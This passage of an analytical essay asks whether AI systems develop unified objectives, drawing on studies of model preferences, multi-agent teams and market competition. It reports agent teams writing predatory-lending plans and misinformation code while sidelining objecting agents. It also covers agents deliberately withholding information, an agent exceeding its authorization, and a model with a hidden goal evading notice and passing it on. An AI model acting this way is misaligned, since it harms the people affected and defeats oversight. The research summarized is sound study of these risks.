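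chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ measures how much the score varies from one answer to the next, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes' average scores differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

The scores predicted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. The largest models had circular preferences about fewer than 1 percent of groups of three outcomes, compared with about a quarter for a model that answered by tossing a coin. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. This is the best evidence that larger networks can have more consistent preferences. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, people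 judged smarter organizations to be less coherent.

However, the format of the questions affects the result. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, it ranked the countries again. The forced choice may have created the ranking, or it may have revealed a real bias that GPT-4o had learned to hide behind "no preference" as the polite answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that we can't infer from GPT-4o's forced choices what it will say when it can decline to choose.

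Other changes that shouldn't matter also changed the answers. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in a separate test of five models, or asked for a number instead of words, the answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that in some of 30 models, the choice between short-term and long-term options depended on which came first. In Anthropic's Claude models, this effect was largest at time horizons of 20 to 50 years.

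Some preferences are less fragile. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), four large models ranked films similarly when the researchers reworded the question, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when the researchers asked which film to recommend to a general audience, but that is a different question, and a human critic's answers would change too.

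A harder test is whether a model's preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. For an endangered species, these might range from survival in one zoo to full recovery in the wild. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model with consistent values should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one against the same statement.

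Sixteen model configurations passed this test on an average of 59.5 percent of ladder-and-statement pairs, even though they ordered rungs of the same ladder correctly about 97 percent of the time. Bigger models didn't do consistently better. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the time, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54 percent. Step-by-step reasoning raised these figures to 59 and 74 percent.

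The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92 percent of the time would pass only about 61 percent of the tests, if its mistakes were independent. The models have preferences, since their answers followed the ladders closely overall. The results mainly count against the claim that size alone makes those preferences consistent.

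### Do the preferences guide behavior?

A model may answer questionnaires consistently without pursuing what it says it prefers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. On questions taken mostly from Quora, the more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). This is partly because some models nearly always pick the option in a particular position, which produces circles when the order is shuffled. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60. On tasks from real occupations, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

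The models in this experiment also chose the shorter version of a job more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained this preference on purpose, since customers often want AI to do tedious work. It resembles the manager's wish for a nicer office, except that the whole network has the preference and no part of it is cheating the others.

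Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The researchers first measured each model's preferences among outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. A single ranking predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

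Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome. Entries written for an outcome that the writing model ranked highly beat those written for one it ranked low only 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The writing models could have done better work, because telling them how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. The sponsor's plans had some effect, since entries written for a sponsor who would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with entries written for no stated cause.

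So these models had consistent rankings that didn't motivate their writing. This weakens the inference from Mazeika and colleagues' scores to a unified objective. The preferences could still matter elsewhere, since the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and writing a better essay is a fairly indirect way to get a preferred outcome. A test in which an agent could bring about the outcome itself, by spending a budget or changing a file, would be more informative.

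Consistency within a single kind of decision is easier to find. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers asked each model how likely the illness was, then used its answers and decisions to infer how bad it treated a missed illness as being, compared with a false alarm. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent, but all of them struggled to describe the trade-off they were making and to adopt a different one when the researchers specified it. Asking a model what it is trying to achieve is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has a single goal.

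## Do teams of AI agents divide as firms do?

Private interests and a narrow view of the business both divide a company's departments, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The two are easier to separate in a team of AI agents, because a developer can build every member from the same model. The copies have no careers or salaries to protect, but the developer can still give each one a different job and let them communicate only by email. If such a team divides as a firm does, conflict of interest can't be the only thing that divides firms.

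The copies aren't exactly alike once they are assigned their jobs. Gilg and colleagues found that a model's preferences changed when it played a different character, so an agent playing a finance director may have different preferences from one playing an engineer. But any such difference comes from a few lines of text, which the developer can rewrite.

### A consultancy staffed by copies

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Sohl-Dickstein is one of them. The paper defines an AI organization as a team whose agents have different roles, communicate and work toward a common goal.

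Ten of the tasks put the agents in a consulting firm. A client sends a request, such as a regional bank that wants to earn more from consumer loans, and the team answers with a written proposal. The researchers modeled the requests on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each has a profitable answer that got a real company into trouble. The team includes managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who search the web. They email each other, and one agent writes the proposal. The single agent gets the same request and a list of the roles, and acts out the firm's discussion before writing. Other AI models then scored each proposal for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave.

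In the two software tasks, a project manager agent divides the job among coding agents, who approve each other's work. One program has to recommend news articles that attract as many views as possible, although false articles tend to attract the most. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored the programs by running them.

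Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single copies of the model, on average across the 12 tasks. The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial-health program instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans that refinance automatically, and minimizing scrutiny from regulators.

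Part of the gap comes from refusals, because they earn a perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. Removing every refusal reduced the single agents' lead on ethics from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, so refusals account for only about a fifth of it. The AI graders might also have been rewarding cautious language, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. The raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. The gap is real, though the AI graders seem to have exaggerated it somewhat.

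Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked without considering the whole proposal. When an agent did object, the other agents often ignored its email and then left it off later ones. Reviewing didn't help much either. In one run of the news task, a coding agent proposed an approach that maximized misinformation. The agent that had to approve it had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved it without mentioning the inconsistency.

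According to Arbital, a company's employees can be expected to object to a monstrous plan. Here, some members of the team did object, but the others worked around them. The single agent was better at refusing, perhaps because it both noticed the problem and wrote the proposal.

The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with flat and hierarchical structures and with more or fewer specialists, and the results weaken this explanation. If narrow jobs cause the problem, teams with more specialists should have behaved noticeably worse, but the gap did not depend strongly on how the team was organized. The number of agents with instructions to ignore ethics clearly did matter.

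The choice of model mattered too. The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, and estimated how far teams fell below single agents on ethics:

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The gap nearly vanished in two of the three settings, so dividing the work doesn't always produce it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. All five models date from 2025. Shen and colleagues note that they studied only two applications and that their human raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists. They add that other designs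 might make teams behave better than single agents.

The Opus 4.1 teams were in one sense more unified than the single agents, because they served the client's request with fewer distractions. But they lost a constraint that each member would probably have applied alone. They resemble List and Pettit's board in this way, which could contradict itself even though every director was consistent.

### Ordinary failures

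Teams also fail at tasks with no ethical side. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of everything the agents wrote and did in seven popular systems for running teams. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. About 44 percent came from system design, such as unclear roles, 32 percent from agents working at cross-purposes, and 24 percent from poor checking of the result. They blame system design more than the individual agents, and redesigning a system improved its results by up to 15.6 percent. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, which are now old, so the percentages may be different today.

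An INSEAD working paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, compares this list with a century of research on human organizations. It argues that any group with a goal, whether of people or programs, has to solve the same problems. Organization researchers commonly list four: dividing the work into tasks, assigning them, getting members to make an effort, and giving members the information they need to coordinate. According to the paper, the failures in 1,642 traces fall "almost perfectly" under such headings.

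The headings are so broad that almost any failure of a group fits under one of them, so a good fit is not very impressive. It is more informative that none of Cemri and colleagues' three groups of failures is about private gain, which an economist would probably list first among the things that go wrong in companies.

A small simulation shows how a team can go wrong without anybody gaining from it. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog essay, describes an imaginary service company in which five agents handled operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. A medical customer had an outage so long that the company should have opened a credit and a review. The finance agent described the cause vaguely. The engineering agent read this and left out the decision that had caused the delay, and the operations agent updated the work order to match. By the sixth round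 the company's records no longer included the cause, and its billing system wrongly showed that the outage clock had stopped. All five agents had seen the decisive evidence in the fifth round but kept to the earlier story in five more write-ups. A single agent in the same scenario did not make this mistake.

The essay also lists scenarios that failed to produce the effect, so the simulation shows that such drift is possible but not that it is common. In one of them, the five agents stopped behaving like separate departments when they could all see the same memo. Leitax's planners had used a similar remedy when they gathered everyone's information into one folder.

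### Copies that don't help each other

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. An agent could ask for a piece or send one for free, and it kept a copy of whatever it sent. The instructions told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. Agents that asked for what they needed and answered every request would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

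| Model | Normal game | Requests sent automatically | Requests answered automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The percentages are shares of those 204 tasks. In the third column, the agents only had to answer requests and hand in finished tasks. In the last, they only had to make requests and hand in finished tasks. OpenAI's o3 did very well when a program answered requests and badly when o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues read the reasoning that agents wrote privately before acting, and concluded that the weak results came from agents deliberately withholding information. Paying the sender a small bonus for each honest answer helped such models a lot.

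Holmström's partners hold back because effort is a burden to them. These agents held back even though helping took nothing from them, which is stranger. The game did give each agent revenue of its own, and a model that has learned from human writing may treat any score of its own as something to compete over. The o3-mini result suggests that the model may instead have coped badly with large numbers of messages. It answered 95 percent of requests in the normal game, so it was mostly willing to help, but it did much worse when the program sent requests to every possible holder in every round.

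Agents with identical weights therefore may not pursue the group's goal, even if their instructions state it. Capability doesn't guarantee that they will either, since o3 was the stronger of the two OpenAI models. Eight models are too few to establish a general relationship between capability and cooperation.

Real conflicts of interest return when agents work for different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures in such teams, such as an agent exceeding what an owner authorized because the limits got lost when another agent handed over the work. These teams resemble a company and its suppliers more than a company's own departments.

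### When a team beats one agent

Firms exist partly because nobody can build an airliner alone. An AI agent can often do the whole job, in which case a team adds coordination work without adding much ability. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when researchers paired them to share the work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared 260 combinations of models and team designs, with the same tools and the same amount of computation. The best predictor of whether extra agents would help was how well one agent did alone. *PACE* (2026) gives their threshold as a single-agent success rate of about 45 percent, above which adding agents tends to make the results worse. Kim and colleagues offer this as a practical rule, not a universal law. In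 an earlier analysis of 180 combinations, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, found that teams did much better on work that agents could do in parallel and worse on work that had to be done step by step.

Other comparisons that give teams and single agents equal computation also favor single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested one agent against five team designs on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The single agent did as well or better unless something impaired its use of the text it was given. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a three-role team only tied with one agent, even when the team had two to three times as much computation.

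A more recent result favors small teams. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave Qwen3.8-27B agents 12 hours on difficult tasks such as writing fast programs for graphics chips and formalizing mathematics. The agents had no manager or roles, but they shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how it scored. The researchers divided 100 agents in different ways and kept the best result from each arrangement. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, by 8 to 30 percent.

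A simple formula explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, then

expected best score = average score + spread × a

where the spread is the standard deviation and a depends on the number of attempts. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5:

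- 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

The formula predicts a 13 percent lead for the teams, and they led by 17 percent. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected result is the average for teams of that size. That average fell on all four tasks when the researchers enlarged the team from 64 to 100 agents, although they ran only one to five teams of each size. Copying probably contributed to the drop. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but can make a large one settle on a single approach too early.

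Wang and colleagues also put a manager in charge of teams of ten. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both the leaderless teams and independent agents, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

Having ten teams solve the same problem without coordinating improved the best result, although the duplication looks like waste, as Leitax's surplus stock did. The method requires an automatic test that scores every attempt. A company can rarely try ten strategies and keep the best one, so it would usually pay for the duplication without getting the benefit.

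### What copying changes

The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh think many of the limits on human firms may not apply to firms of AI agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), they point out that people communicate slowly and know more than they can explain, while programs can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, but developers could in principle design an agent's rewards so that it never shirks. When one agent learns something useful, its developer can give the improvement to all the others.

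Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* takes the idea much further. Patel imagines a future Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies see, and the company could copy whole teams that had worked well. Because the copies could share their internal representations directly, Patel expects almost no miscommunication. Such a company would have no agency costs among its managers and would act like a single mind. Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

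Experiments with current agents show that copying alone isn't enough to unify a team, though they don't refute Patel, who is describing much more capable systems. The consultants in Shen et al. and the traders in Yadav et al. were copies, yet they ignored colleagues' concerns and withheld information. Most of the unity in Patel's picture comes from merging what the copies learn. The agents in these experiments stayed separate and exchanged text, which is much closer to how people in a company work.

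Copying also removes useful differences between agents. Averaging forecasts, as Leitax did, works only if the mistakes differ, and Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake. The ease of replacing an agent could also make a team worse at hearing bad news. A company that dismisses an employee for objecting has to find and train a successor, and the employee may go to a regulator. An AI team could restart an objecting agent with different instructions in seconds.

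Bargaining between AI agents may be harder than between people. In Cyert and March's theory of the firm, managers hold their coalition together with side payments. But developers usually train an agent on a narrow goal, such as the number of customers served, so there is little it can offer another agent or would want in return. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may need something like money or records of past favors. They also cite experiments in which agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other.

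### Training a team on one reward

Developers could go further and train a whole team on one shared reward, much as the engineer adjusts both partners' efforts to raise their total surplus. None of the team experiments described here tested this. Their agents were copies of already trained models that were told the common goal in their instructions, and Yadav and colleagues' bonus was a rule of the game, not a training reward.

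A shared reward should remove any advantage an agent gets from withholding information, but it makes credit assignment harder, because an agent that does a good web search is penalized when another agent writes a bad proposal. Researchers at DeepMind found a related problem in 2017 when they trained pairs of simple agents on a joint reward. Sometimes one agent learned to do the job while the other learned to do almost nothing, because its clumsy early attempts got in its partner's way. The researchers called this the lazy agent problem. A shared reward can therefore produce idleness even in an agent with no aversion to effort.

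Limited communication would remain too. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed an economic theory of teams whose members want the same thing but know different things. Suppose demand for a product will be either 50 or 150 units, with equal probability, and only the sales agent knows which. Each unit sold earns $1 and each unsold unit loses $1. A production agent that doesn't know the demand earns $50 on average, however many units between 50 and 150 it makes. If it knew, it would average $100. Training on total profit would teach the sales agent to pass on the number, if it had a channel for doing so. But a team can't send everything to everyone, because each agent would then have to read all of it and the team would lose the advantage of dividing the work.

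A shared reward also unites a team only around what the reward measures. If a developer had trained the consultancy on business scores alone, leaving the objectors off the emails would have helped its scores, so training would have reinforced the practice and made the team more unified but worse behaved.

### A goal from outside

The consultants, traders and coders in these experiments all got their goal from the researchers, and each team's failures came from carrying it out badly or dropping something that mattered. In Cyert and March's firm, by contrast, goals come out of bargaining among the members and change when the coalition does. So the experiments support a narrow version of the argument from firms, that divided work and limited communication can make a group behave incoherently even if no member has anything to gain. They are much weaker evidence that a capable system can do without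 a unified objective, since these teams had one in their instructions.

The same caution applies to scheming. If a model had a lasting hidden goal, its copies would presumably share it, so no conflict of interest would stop them from working together. They might still bungle a plan that needed ten of them if they cooperated as poorly as o3 did in Yadav and colleagues' game, but a plan that needed only one agent would avoid that problem.

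## Does competition among AI systems run faster?

Two processes shape the AI models that people use, and they run at very different speeds. During training, gradient descent repeatedly corrects a network's weights. After release, customers compare the model with its rivals, and developers decide which models to keep selling.

Training is much faster than competition among released models, though it can still take a long time. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the first stage alone can take months. A 90-day run that changed every weight once every ten seconds would make about 780,000 corrections. In the autumn of 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, which was unusually fast. At that rate, customers would get about seven new models from Google in 90 days.

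The market can still affect what training leaves undecided. The three two-weight networks did equally well in training, but a customer who needed the right answer to a new example would have noticed the difference between them. Similarly, the market can favor a patchwork of heuristics over an agent with a unified objective, or the reverse, if one does better on customers' work.

### How long companies last

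Market selection among companies is slow. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Their typical half-life was about ten years, so roughly 6.7 percent disappeared each year. British companies seem similar. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021), only 19 of 1,513 survived the 70 years after 1948, a half-life of about 11 years if the same share disappeared each year. Small private businesses close more often. Official statistics for Britain and the United States generally show about a tenth of all businesses closing each year.

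Companies in the North American data disappeared far more often through mergers or acquisitions (45.1 percent of disappearances) than through bankruptcy (4.5 percent) or liquidation (3.5 percent). Bankruptcy and liquidation together removed only about one listed company in 190 each year. The true failure rate is probably higher, since 43 percent of the companies that disappeared left the data for unspecified reasons or because they lost their listing.

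Daepp and colleagues also found that old companies disappeared about as often as young ones. If competition removed badly run companies, one might expect the old ones to be better run and to last longer. Selection may be weak, or companies may get worse with age about as fast as selection improves the average. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because even real selection can be hard to detect. In the example of 100 firms, where patchworks close more often than firms with a unified goal, the closure rate among the original firms falls only from 10 to 9 percent in 25 years.

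### How long AI models last

AI models appear and are replaced much faster than firms. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on October 1, 2026, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* says that Neon replaced it seven weeks later. The title of Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) suggests that smaller models had also been arriving quickly.

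The lead also changes quickly. In early September, Fortune reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On October 28, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first, although only selected users could try the model. Three weeks later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked above Google's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

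Customers can respond to a new model within days. According to *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google began offering Neon to developers and paying subscribers on the day it announced the model. A software company that uses a model over the internet can often switch by changing the model's name in its code and rerunning its tests. A bank that needs a security review, or a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model, will take longer.

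A model's lifespan shouldn't be compared directly with a company's, because a model is a product. Phone makers replace their phones every year or so, and this doesn't make the companies more unified. Google went from tenth place to first and then to third under the same ownership. But for the question of scheming, the model is the right thing to look at, since the model is what might have a hidden goal. So the fast turnover of models matters if something carries over from one model to the next.

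### What exact copying changes

In the example of 100 firms, if new firms start from scratch, running a round of competition every month instead of every year would bring the share of unified firms to its 60 percent ceiling sooner, but would not raise the ceiling.

Exact copying removes this limit. The ratio of unified firms to patchworks then grows in every round by the ratio of their survival rates, 0.92 ÷ 0.88. The industry starts with equal numbers and reaches 99 percent when there are 99 unified firms for every patchwork:

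rounds needed = ln 99 ÷ ln (0.92 ÷ 0.88) ≈ 103

This takes a century at one round a year, but under nine years at one a month. The table also shows what happens if competition is harsher on patchworks while unified firms still close at 8 percent per round.

| Patchworks closing each round | Rounds to reach 99% unified | Time at one round a year | Time at one round a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 103 | 103 years | 8.6 years |
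| 20% | 33 | 33 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 8 | 8 years | 8 months |

These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how much more often patchworks fail, either among companies or among AI models, and they may fail less often.

Software can be copied exactly. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose copies play as well as the original. When a model becomes popular, every customer gets the same weights, so any goals or habits in the model spread unchanged.

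But the next model is not an exact copy. Developers reuse data, code and training methods, and can train a new model on an old one's answers, but they also change a lot. Amodei said in the 2024 interview that a model's "personality" can change unpredictably with each version. In terms of the Price equation, inheritance is excellent within a version but uncertain between versions. If the successors of unified models too often fail to be unified, patchworks eventually win, and faster rounds of competition only make them win sooner.

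Chance also matters more when there are few competitors. Suppose there are four models, two unified and two patchworks, and they drop out one at a time at the original rates. Each replacement copies a survivor. Whenever the balance shifts, it is 1.5 times as likely to shift toward the unified models, yet the patchworks still take over completely with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 1.5²) ≈ 0.31

With 100 firms, half of each kind, this would practically never happen. But there are few leading AI developers, so a patchwork could dominate because its developer happened to have better chips or a better sales team.

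### Does speed make a single goal more likely?

Fast competition may also be brief. Zvi, in *AI #195*, a newsletter from November 2026, wrote that AI systems able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. If the contest ended then because one system had pulled far ahead, there would be time for only about seven rounds of seven weeks each. With the original closure rates and perfect copying, the unified share would rise from 50 to 58 percent. If half the patchworks dropped out each round, it would reach almost 99 percent. Whether seven rounds are enough therefore depends on how much a unified goal helps, which nobody knows.

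Conditions may also change before selection can perfect any design. One of Yudkowsky's requirements for selection is that the same traits keep helping. In AI, even the tests change quickly. Artificial Analysis reported results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode v1.1 in late October, and three weeks later Google reported results on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0. If unified models had an advantage in one round and patchworks had an equal advantage in the next, the two would roughly cancel.

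Changing conditions may favor general planning ability, because a planner can adapt when old habits stop working. But a system can have that ability while taking its goals from whoever is using it, so this is not an argument for unity.

Buyers choose models for their price, speed and quality of work, not for having a unified goal. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Neon scored 59, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored 58. The average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable. With scores this close, many customers would choose on price, and a unified goal would help a model only if it made the model cheaper or noticeably better.

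Customers can also use several models at once. Google sells Carbon for its hardest and longest projects, Hydrogen for quick everyday work, and Neon for work in between. Neon can also direct a group of Hydrogen agents working in parallel. Such a market can support different kinds of system, so even very fast competition doesn't have to leave only one.

Developers also don't have to wait for the market, because they can redesign a model deliberately. If a developer believed that a unified objective would improve its product, it could try to build one into the next version, which might achieve in one round what would take selection dozens. But the qualities developers advertise don't all favor a unified objective. Google advertises Neon's second place for steerability, which measures how well a model adapts when users correct it mid-task and so rewards giving up the current plan when asked.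 Google also advertises Neon's first place on Vending-Bench 2, a long simulation of running a business that rewards sticking to one aim.

### Preparing for surprises

The companies we see today have survived recessions, wars and new technologies. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that this kind of test does something that training doesn't. Their title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with measurable probabilities from uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

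The paper's main example is the zebra mussel, which traveled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The mussels had not evolved for those lakes in particular, yet they spread quickly and displaced native species. Lehman and colleagues credit a process they call "diversify-and-filter", in which evolution keeps producing different organisms and the ones that can't cope with later conditions die out. They put markets in the same category. Machine learning mostly follows "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect the problems they can foresee, train one system on them, and release it into a world that keeps changing.

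Filtering of this kind takes time, so a faster market may do less of it. Consider a shock that happens on average once in ten years. A company that lasts ten years has about a 65 percent chance of experiencing it, but a model that a developer replaces after seven weeks has a chance of about 1 percent. A popular model receives a huge variety of unusual requests in seven weeks because so many people use it, but it won't be tested by a banking crisis unless one happens in that time.

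This makes the long survival of incoherent companies more impressive than the success of any AI model, but it doesn't show that patchworks handle surprises better than unified systems do. Lehman and colleagues do warn that optimizing hard for foreseen conditions can make a system more fragile in unforeseen ones. They mention the 2007 mortgage crisis, before which lenders had assumed that many risky loans would not fail together. They also say that nothing prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter methods, and some developers already do on a small scale, as Google DeepMind did with its Quake-playing agents.

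Customers can reject only the faults they notice, and a model's short life gives them little time to notice scheming. A model with a hidden goal that affected its behavior only when a rare opportunity came along would probably not lose any sales in seven weeks. If the developer trained the next model partly on the current model's answers, some of the goal might carry over.

### Slowing the race on purpose

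Developers can also choose to go more slowly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what people intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI.

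The effect is probably small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expects a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to make later models more capable. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would gain about two months.

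The 100-firm example shows the same difference between delaying once and waiting in every round. At seven weeks a round, 103 rounds take about 14 years. A single six-week delay adds less than 1 percent to that, but a two-week wait in every round adds four years if developers can't use the waiting time for something else.

Neither measure stops Anthropic from selling the models it has already trained. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. It also mentions that Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, and this third measure does slow the market.

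Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check when Anthropic would have started training or when it actually does. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the documents for its stock-market listing. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that the company rescheduled something.

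Competition also limits how far any one developer will slow down. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

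## Would highly capable rivals still leave room for slack?

Leitax's surplus stock let sales, production and finance each keep their own plan without resolving their disagreements. Slack helps firms in other ways too. Spare cash can let a company lose a large customer without closing a department, and spare time can let it try things that may fail. 3M has long let its engineers spend about 15 percent of their working hours on projects they choose, and one of them used that time to develop the Post-it note.

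Unless something protects a firm with slack, a cheaper competitor will take its customers. A firm with few rivals can charge enough to cover its waste, and high entry costs keep new rivals away. Managers can also hide waste from owners, who see the accounts but not the daily work. But many firms probably survive only because their rivals are just as wasteful. Highly capable AI systems competing with each other might not be wasteful enough to protect one another in this way.

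### A wasteful firm and an efficient one

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price depends on their total output, Q:

P = 100 − Q

The efficient firm spends $20 on each unit. The wasteful firm spends $20 + s, where s is its slack per unit. If they compete on price, customers buy from whichever is cheaper. The efficient firm can charge slightly less than $20 + s, which the wasteful firm can't match without losing money, so even one cent of slack loses the wasteful firm every sale.

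Firms sometimes compete on quantity instead. Each decides how much to produce, and the price then settles at whatever level sells it all. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces:

efficient firm's output = (80 − wasteful firm's output) ÷ 2

wasteful firm's output = (80 − s − efficient firm's output) ÷ 2

Solving the two equations gives (80 + s)/3 for the efficient firm and (80 − 2s)/3 for the wasteful one, which stays in business until s reaches 40.

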